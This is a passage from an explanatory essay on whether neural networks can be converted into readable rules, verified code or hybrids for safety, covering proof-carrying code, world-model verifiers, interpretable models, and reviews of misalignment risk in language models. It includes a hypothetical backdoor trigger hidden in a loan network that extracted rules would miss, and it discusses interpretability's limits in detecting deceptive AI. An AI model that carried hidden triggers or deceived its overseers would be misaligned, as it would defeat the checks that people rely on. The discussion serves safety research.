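d'Avila Garcez wants to keep the network and correct it through the neurosymbolic cycle. Suppose extraction gives the rule "if A, then B", where A and B stand for groups of active neurons. An expert can then ask whether B ever occurs without A, or what is the smallest change to A that would make B unlikely. The answers show what to correct in the next round of training. d'Avila Garcez hopes that this will make AI safer through "verifiable descriptions of network modules". But the system in use is still a network, so someone has to check that it has kept the corrections. In the X-ray experiments described earlier, the retrained network did not keep the expert's rules.

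In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose replacing the network with code. They write that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution". They argue that weights are easier to train than programs, but that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as well.

Their plan has three stages. AI discovers the algorithm, then turns it into *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Finally, an industry standard ensures that powerful hardware runs only code with such a proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but people control the specification, and AI is not allowed to write the proof checker. A checker can be small enough for people to inspect even if they can't follow the proofs it accepts. One for the formal language Metamath has 300 lines of Python.

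Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to obtain the code. A model could write down its own knowledge, as a physicist can state the laws that govern a falling ball. They concede that this may require human-level general intelligence, in which case it would come too late to make the first such system safe. Alternatively, a second AI could study the model's weights. MIPS, which Tegmark later helped to develop, does this for very small networks.

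They call their plan the only path to controllable general AI, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, which a capable adversary might find. That is a reason to look for proofs, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. A device with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them one by one.

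A third proposal is to write down knowledge about the world instead of the network's own knowledge. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes the system's surroundings and the effects of its actions
- a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable outcomes
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification

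The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should err on the side of caution. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A cautious model might use a braking rate of only 4 metres per second every second, which gives a stopping distance of 12.5 metres. A proof that the car always leaves 12.5 metres also covers the real brakes. It doesn't cover an icy road where the brakes slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, because the car would need 50 metres to stop.

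In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could also estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm. Neither this proposal nor that of Dalrymple and colleagues requires decoding an existing network, but both need a sufficiently good model of the world.

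### Training a readable model from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers it unnecessary to train a network first for many decisions, and recommends training interpretable models directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched a network perfectly could replace it. If the match is imperfect, people don't know which explanations to trust, since an explanatory model with 90% fidelity disagrees with the network on one decision in ten.

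One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

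A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list by this measure in less than a minute. A short list also makes clerical errors less likely. If 1% of entries are mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one typing mistake.

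Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data like these, where every input already has a meaning. For images, Rudin suggests building some interpretability into the network. No rule list translates languages or writes software as well as a language model does, so direct training isn't yet an alternative for those tasks. Finding the best short model can also be computationally very hard, and a network can help, as it did with TREPAN's trees for heart disease.

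Rudin's objection applies most clearly when an organisation keeps the network and offers the written version as an explanation of it. If the written version replaces the network, the organisation has an interpretable model, as Rudin wants. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful in developing such a model.

Rudin also discusses a possible law that would ban deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Either law would make developers try interpretable models first.

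### Faults that the written version leaves out

The pneumonia rules revealed one dangerous pattern but not others. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the same data. It consists of 56 graphs, most of which show how a patient's predicted risk changes with a single factor, such as age. One graph showed the asthma pattern again, and others showed that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain also had a lower predicted risk, probably because they too had received faster or more intensive care.

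In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) believes that the old network had learned a similar pattern for chest pain and heart disease to the one for asthma, and that the researchers didn't know because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. If they had corrected the network only for asthma and then used it, doctors might have sent heart patients home.

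A written version of a network can also miss behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Suppose a dishonest developer trains a loan network to approve every application that contains a certain reference number. Rules fitted to ordinary applications will not mention that number, so the back door remains if the bank deploys the network but disappears if it deploys the rules instead.

Replacement is therefore safer than explanation when the original may contain hidden faults. But it can remove rare behaviour that people need, such as a car's response to a child running out from behind a bus. A high average fidelity would not reveal the loss, so engineers need to test the replacement separately on rare, dangerous situations, and they may not think of all of them.

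### Models too large to write down

Even d'Avila Garcez, who supports conversion, calls extracting knowledge from large language models "a daunting task, if not impossible", and prefers to work on small parts of a network. Small parts are easier to describe, but errors in the descriptions can add up. If a network has 1,000 parts and each description is right 99.9% of the time, the combined description is right only about 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and that any single error makes the combined description wrong.

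Some interpretability researchers have also become more doubtful about complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability research is unlikely to provide highly reliable safety checks for very capable systems, though he still recommends it as one safeguard among several. Later that year, his team described its move from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

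Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to automate this work, which people mostly did by hand in 2023. They expected AI to speed it up greatly, and some of this has happened. For example, AI agents wrote neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues. Automation makes it easier to describe millions of parts, but someone still has to combine the descriptions into an account of the whole model that a person or a verifier can check.

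### Proofs of the wrong property

Verification can't find a fault that the specification allows. Software that checked the pneumonia rules against the hospital records would have approved the asthma rule, because that rule matched the records. The doctors could explain the danger because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients.

Cooper and colleagues stated the project's assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthmatic patients showed that this could be false. The best test would have been to assign patients at random to home or hospital care, but Cooper and colleagues point out that this would have been unethical, since some severely ill patients would have gone without hospital care.

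The right specification also depends on who uses the model. Caruana notes that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should treat asthma as lowering the risk, because those patients will receive intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He recommends keeping variables such as asthma in a model that people can read and edit, rather than deleting them from the data.

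More general systems are even harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" are hard to formalise. They suggest starting with narrower properties, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Belle and Marcus also concede that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

The best reply is that people can notice problems in a readable model that they had not thought to specify, as happened with asthma. This applies only if people can read the converted model. A million lines of verified code may satisfy every stated requirement and still contain an "asthma rule" that nobody has noticed. Proof and readability therefore protect in different ways, and a conversion may provide one without the other.

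### The cost in performance

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when verified software replaces a network. They are right that some program can always match the network, since a programmer could copy every weight into a Python file and write code that does the same multiplications. But that program would be as hard to understand and verify as the network. Their argument doesn't establish that a program simple enough to verify would perform equally well.

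For some tasks, a model that people can read predicts about as well as one they can't. The model made of graphs scored 85.7% on the pneumonia data by the measure described above, compared with 84.6% for random forests, a popular method that is hard to interpret. Caruana reports that the model made of graphs was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the researchers find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions significantly.

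Results were less encouraging on other tasks, such as the simulated running robot and the game Seaquest. Pneumonia records and electrical inspections provide a limited number of meaningful inputs. Tasks that depend on images, language or long sequences of actions are harder to capture in a short model.

The choice of measure matters too. Ambrosino and colleagues trained several sets of pneumonia rules, varying the penalty for classifying patients who died as "low risk". The table shows two of these rule sets, tested on 4,352 patients, of whom 451 died.

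| Rule set | Overall accuracy | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error count equally | 89.9% | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) |
| Missed deaths count 30 times as much | 44.6% | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) |

The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so the second set suited them better, even though it misclassified more than half of the patients. Most of its errors were survivors classified as high risk. Similarly, a converted model that is less accurate overall may be the better choice if it makes fewer of the most harmful errors.

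### Whether reliable reasoning requires a hybrid

Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI also claim that networks can't reason reliably without symbolic help. This is a separate question from whether to convert a model, because neither good reasoning nor readability guarantees the other, even in a hybrid.

d'Avila Garcez bases the claim partly on the accumulation of errors. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the previous ones. If every step of an argument is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, an argument of 50 steps is right only 36% of the time. A logic program can apply the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" through any number of steps without introducing new errors.

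This advantage covers only the application of the rules. If the rules come from a network and some are wrong, a long chain of them can still lead to a false conclusion. A language model can also check its work and correct earlier steps, so its errors do not have to accumulate at a constant rate.

Belle and Marcus call hybrids "likely necessary" for progress, though not sufficient. They argue that reliable answers about the world require a world model, which a hybrid can provide. They also cite 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce in which language models struggled with algorithmic puzzles and with business tasks that took several turns of conversation.

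The Scientific American article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) reports a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The computer scientist Richard Sutton disagreed, arguing that methods that use more data and computing power have repeatedly outperformed those based on human knowledge.

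Results from autumn 2026 count against the strongest form of the claim. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported the release in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* and attributed the withdrawals to a sign error. The limitations that Belle and Marcus cite from 2025 are therefore poor evidence about what later models can do.

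It is less clear whether neural networks alone deserve credit for these results. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Such successes may support Belle and Marcus's view under their broad definition of a hybrid, but are no particular reason to prefer a design like DeepProbLog, which uses logic to produce every answer.

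The evidence better supports the narrower claim that symbolic checkers help people find out which of a model's arguments are correct, even if the model can produce correct arguments without them. These checkers work well in mathematics, where the rules of proof are exact. Doctors and lawyers have no comparable way to check most of their reasoning.

Hybrids can also learn from less data. Scientific American describes work by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao on questions about objects in images, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. According to Mao, a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while a hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, the hybrid reaches 92%. This shows a clear benefit from adding symbolic reasoning to a network, but it doesn't show that reliable reasoning requires it.

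### Where conversion is practical today

Conversion is most practical for simple control policies, small models that have to run on low-power chips, and classifiers with a modest number of meaningful inputs. These are the systems for which the methods described earlier produce complete rules, trees or short programs. For many medical and financial decisions, developers can also follow Rudin's advice and train a readable model directly. Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems that add up a few points for each risk factor.

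Stan and colleagues recommend extraction for organisations that need to give reasons for a network's decisions without retraining it. They recommend building symbolic knowledge into the model instead if certain properties must always hold. They also found that only a minority of the studies they reviewed explicitly linked their methods to policy or risk controls, so much of this work still has little connection to the procedures organisations use to approve a system.

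Developers of the most capable language models release them without converting them into explicit knowledge, relying mainly on safety training, tests and monitoring. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's case that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals.

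METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". As models become more capable, this protection will weaken and developers will need better evidence about how their models behave. Conversion can't yet supply that evidence for models of this size.
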